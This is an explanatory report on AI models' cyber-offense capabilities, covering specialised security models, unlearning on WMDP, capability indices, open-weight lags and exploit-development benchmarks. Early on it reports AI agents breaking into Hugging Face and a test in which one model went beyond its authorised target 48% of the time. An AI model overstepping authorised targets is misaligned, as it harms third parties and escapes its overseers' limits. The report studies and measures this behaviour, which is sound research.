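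Between finishing GPT-5.6-Cyber's training and announcing the model, OpenAI used it to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. The model also found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could use together. OpenAI did not report running the same search with GPT-5.6 Sol, so these finds can't be credited to the extra training.

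### Training a model to stay in scope

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities and to stay within the limits researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as an Astra model, from the same family as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra.

A model trained to stay within authorised limits could score lower on a security test that rewards any route to the flag, even if it had lost none of its ability. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

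The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra had already saturated ExploitBench, so a specialised model could score little higher there. It also slightly outscored GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, so a specialised model's lead can evidently disappear within a single generation. But general-purpose models may now include much of the security training that OpenAI once gave only to specialists, so these results don't show that general skills alone closed the gap.

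### Removing knowledge instead of practice

Developers can also try to remove security knowledge. They can filter documents about it out of the training data, or they can use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it can no longer use certain information.

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark in 2024 and used it in an early test of unlearning. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 1,987 on cybersecurity. They applied their unlearning method to a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on the cyber questions fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by only about one point.

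The model also got worse at ordinary computer security questions that a defender or student might ask, though this wasn't apparent from the average score. The general tests mostly measured knowledge and conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether unlearning would make a model worse at long coding tasks.

Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of hacking skill, as the CAIBench results showed. A model that fails the WMDP questions may have lost facts it could look up during an attack, and may still be able to read code, run experiments and notice a bug.

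Beam's developers filtered attack material out of its training data, but the model still matched comparable open-weight models on cyber tests. Also removing ordinary code, which contains many bugs and fixes, would take away material that a model needs to learn programming.

Anthropic faced the same overlap when it set the filters for Opus 5. It let all customers use the model to find flaws in source code, because programmers need to do this to write secure software. It kept blocking the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. A filter can separate these two kinds of request even though they require much of the same knowledge.

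## Does the skill rise in step with general capability?

Models that score higher on general tests are usually better at hacking too. The clearest exception came in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend in security, especially in exploit development. It is harder to establish whether the model was equally far above the trend in other areas, which matters because a jump in security alone would point to security training.

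### Putting many tests on one scale

Individual benchmarks saturate, so researchers combine many of them. Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and lists detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress as one of its uses.

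Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and a model's expected score on it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (a) determines how fast scores rise as capability increases beyond that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope saturates quickly. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together.

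In an invented example where every slope is 1, model A scores 73% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. By the formula, its capability is 1 above the easy test's difficulty and 2 below the hard test's, so the two tests are 3 apart. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts its capability 2 above model A's. It should therefore score about 95% on the easy test.

The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One can express a model's lead in months by drawing a line through the leading models' scores over time and finding the date at which the line reaches the new model's score.

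### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

In June 2026, Epoch AI applied a modified version of this method to about fifteen security benchmarks, including Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges. Scores on the resulting cyber index had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models probably beat the trend, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

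The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at hacking than an early checkpoint of the model. Epoch AI explains that some people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good because some of the tests used the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Checkpoints of one model often share their pretraining. If these two did, the improvement came from later training, not from a bigger model or more text.

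Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges, all of which require exploiting weaknesses. Epoch AI's scores for ExploitBench and the ranges include partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump.

The index also depends on judgement calls. Epoch AI assumes only 65% of ExploitGym's flaws can be exploited as required, which raises Mythos Preview's score there from 17.5% to 27%. Assuming any share of 50% or more gives a similar result. One component test only requires models to turn plain instructions into command-line code, so the cyber index partly measures general skill.

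### The same models on general tests

GPT-5.5 was close to the trend on general tests. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, a rise of about one point a month. At that rate, the score would reach 158.8 by late April, when GPT-5.5 came out, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. This trend is rough because it rests on two models, and each score is uncertain by several points. Still, there is no sign of a general lead comparable to GPT-5.5's three-month lead on the cyber index.

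Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, also found that GPT-5.5 had only a modest lead. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 60 on the firm's general index, three points above both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

The main evidence for Mythos Preview is Anthropic's internal index, which rose faster than before in the lead-up to the model. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, Anthropic adapted the group's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index's scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the public ones, and outsiders can't check how many of the added benchmarks involve security. Mythos Preview also set records on coding tests, so its jump extended beyond security.

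If only cyber skill had jumped, targeted training would be the natural explanation, since better general reasoning or persistence should also improve coding and other long tasks. Even then, a jump mainly in complete exploits wouldn't prove targeted training, because a small general gain in reliability can multiply success on long tasks. Coding skill also jumped, but that doesn't rule out targeted training. Anthropic could have expanded both kinds of training in the same months, or used coding tasks that doubled as security practice.

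### What a correlation can't separate

In an early systematic study, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one general score and checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including WMDP, but WMDP's multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to hacking skill.

Newer scores from agent tests show a similar pattern, at least in a very small sample. The table sets Epoch AI's general scores beside success rates on AISI's expert tasks, as gentic.news reported them:

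| Model | General index | Expert cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 71.4% |

The two models with almost the same general score did about equally well at hacking, and the model with a higher general score did better. Opus 4.7's results therefore show no clear effect from Anthropic's attempt to hold back its cyber skill, though with so few tasks, a small effect could have been missed.

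A single general score also can't describe all of a model's abilities. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one, and cites an Epoch AI analysis that also found more than one dimension in benchmark scores. For example, Claude Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests but trailed it in exploit development.

Even a perfect correlation would leave the main question open. Suppose a model's cyber score depends on its general ability G and its security practice S:

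cyber score = a × G + b × S

Now suppose developers add security practice as their models improve, so that S = c × G. Then

cyber score = (a + bc) × G

Under these assumptions, cyber scores rise exactly in line with general ability, whatever a and b are. If the combined slope is 2, general ability might explain all of the rise (a = 2, b = 0) or none of it (a = 0, bc = 2). Testing more models of the same kind wouldn't show which. That would require comparing models with the same general ability but different amounts of security practice, and developers rarely publish how much practice they gave.

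Between 2024 and 2026, the leading companies built bigger models, did more reinforcement learning on code, and in at least one case (GPT-5.3-Codex) began training directly on finding vulnerabilities. Anything that grew over those years will correlate with hacking scores, whether or not it caused them to rise.

### Do open-weight models lag further behind in security?

Developers of open-weight models may have chosen a different mix of training. If security skill needs practice and these developers provided too little of it, their models should be further behind in security than in general ability.

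At first sight, open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cyber skill than in general capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was six to seven months behind closed models. The Decoder reports that the Lyptus study of time horizons found a similar cyber lag of 5.7 months.

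These figures describe different models at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, after Barry's comparison, and could have narrowed the cyber gap too. Kimi was 64 days behind when it was released, and the other 29 days in the count are the time that had passed since.

It is fairer to compare the same open model on both kinds of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives general lags for two models that AISI tested on security in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

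| Open model | General index | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | AISI's 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

Both models were further behind in security. GLM-5.2's extra lag was small on narrow tasks, which test one skill at a time, and large on the network attack. There it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI says such a stall could mean the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or couldn't keep up a long plan. If the second explanation is right, much of the extra lag has little to do with security. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

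Public tests may make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. AISI's tasks are also private, and a cyber lag of 4–7 months is not unusually long for private tests and may even be short.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another lag of about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Open models can evidently be that far behind on a task unrelated to hacking.

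Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag in general capability is also less certain than it looks. In May 2026 it put them four months, or eight points, behind on its general index. But it compares eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the same lag can be read as four months or as more than eight. Together, the open-weight figures offer at most weak support for the idea that security needs its own training.

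### Same base model, better hacking

GLM-5.3 gives a more direct test of whether size and pretraining drive the skill. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, its score for exploit development more than doubled from GLM-5.2's, although Z.ai did not change the base model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
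| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam (agent tasks) | 23.8 | 28.5 |

A bigger model or new pretraining text can't explain these gains, so they presumably came from later training. Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says it appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning. KrASIA says Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model. Its training could still have included some security tasks in a broad mix, as Xiaomi's did, where they made up 4%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese labs in general as fine-tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks.

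Security was not a clear outlier, although KrASIA considers the security gain even larger than the coding gain. The comparison depends on the measure. ExploitBench rose by 30 points and Terminal-Bench by 24, but the Terminal-Bench score is six times what it was. On the scale that capability indices use, with the same slope for every benchmark, command-line work improved by 2.1 units, exploit development by 1.3 and long coding tasks by 0.9.

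Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation. In Z.ai's tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a September report for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model can still build complete exploits on its own.

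### Finding flaws and exploiting them grew differently

Epoch AI's cyber index mostly measures exploit development, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is mostly in that skill. Cheng and colleagues found the improvement in all three groups of software in ExploitGym. On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 smart contracts.

Memory of published attacks doesn't seem to explain the jump. In one ExploitBench task, known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. One of the benchmark's creators said there was no public information about the technique. This researcher and another expert had discussed the same approach privately and dismissed it as too complex.

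The evidence about vulnerability discovery is much less clear. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Recorded vulnerabilities surged under Project Glasswing, but funding surged too. Because many searchers can look for flaws in parallel, more spending can turn up more flaws even if the model is no better.

Reports from Anthropic's partners suggest that Mythos Preview is a strong model, but they don't show how much stronger it is than earlier ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged it as good as elite security researchers but said the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies received free credits, so they aren't neutral.

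Earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large project. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more flaws than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Skill at writing exploits helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

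Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to measuring discovery directly, but the published figures for Opus 4.8 conflict. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.8 caused a crash on 61.5% of targets, Mythos Preview on 76.7% and Mythos 5 on 80%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8. The two figures for Opus 4.8 add up to 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets without a crash. If 61.5% is right, the gap between Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models is modest, and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than a factor of two.

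A commercial test suggests that a model can become good at finding vulnerabilities without deliberate security training. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Opus 5 were the top two models at detecting vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

A fair test of vulnerability discovery would give an older model the same software and budget as a newer one. Anthropic's crash test of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came fairly close. Minor crashes increased far less sharply between the two models than complete takeovers did.
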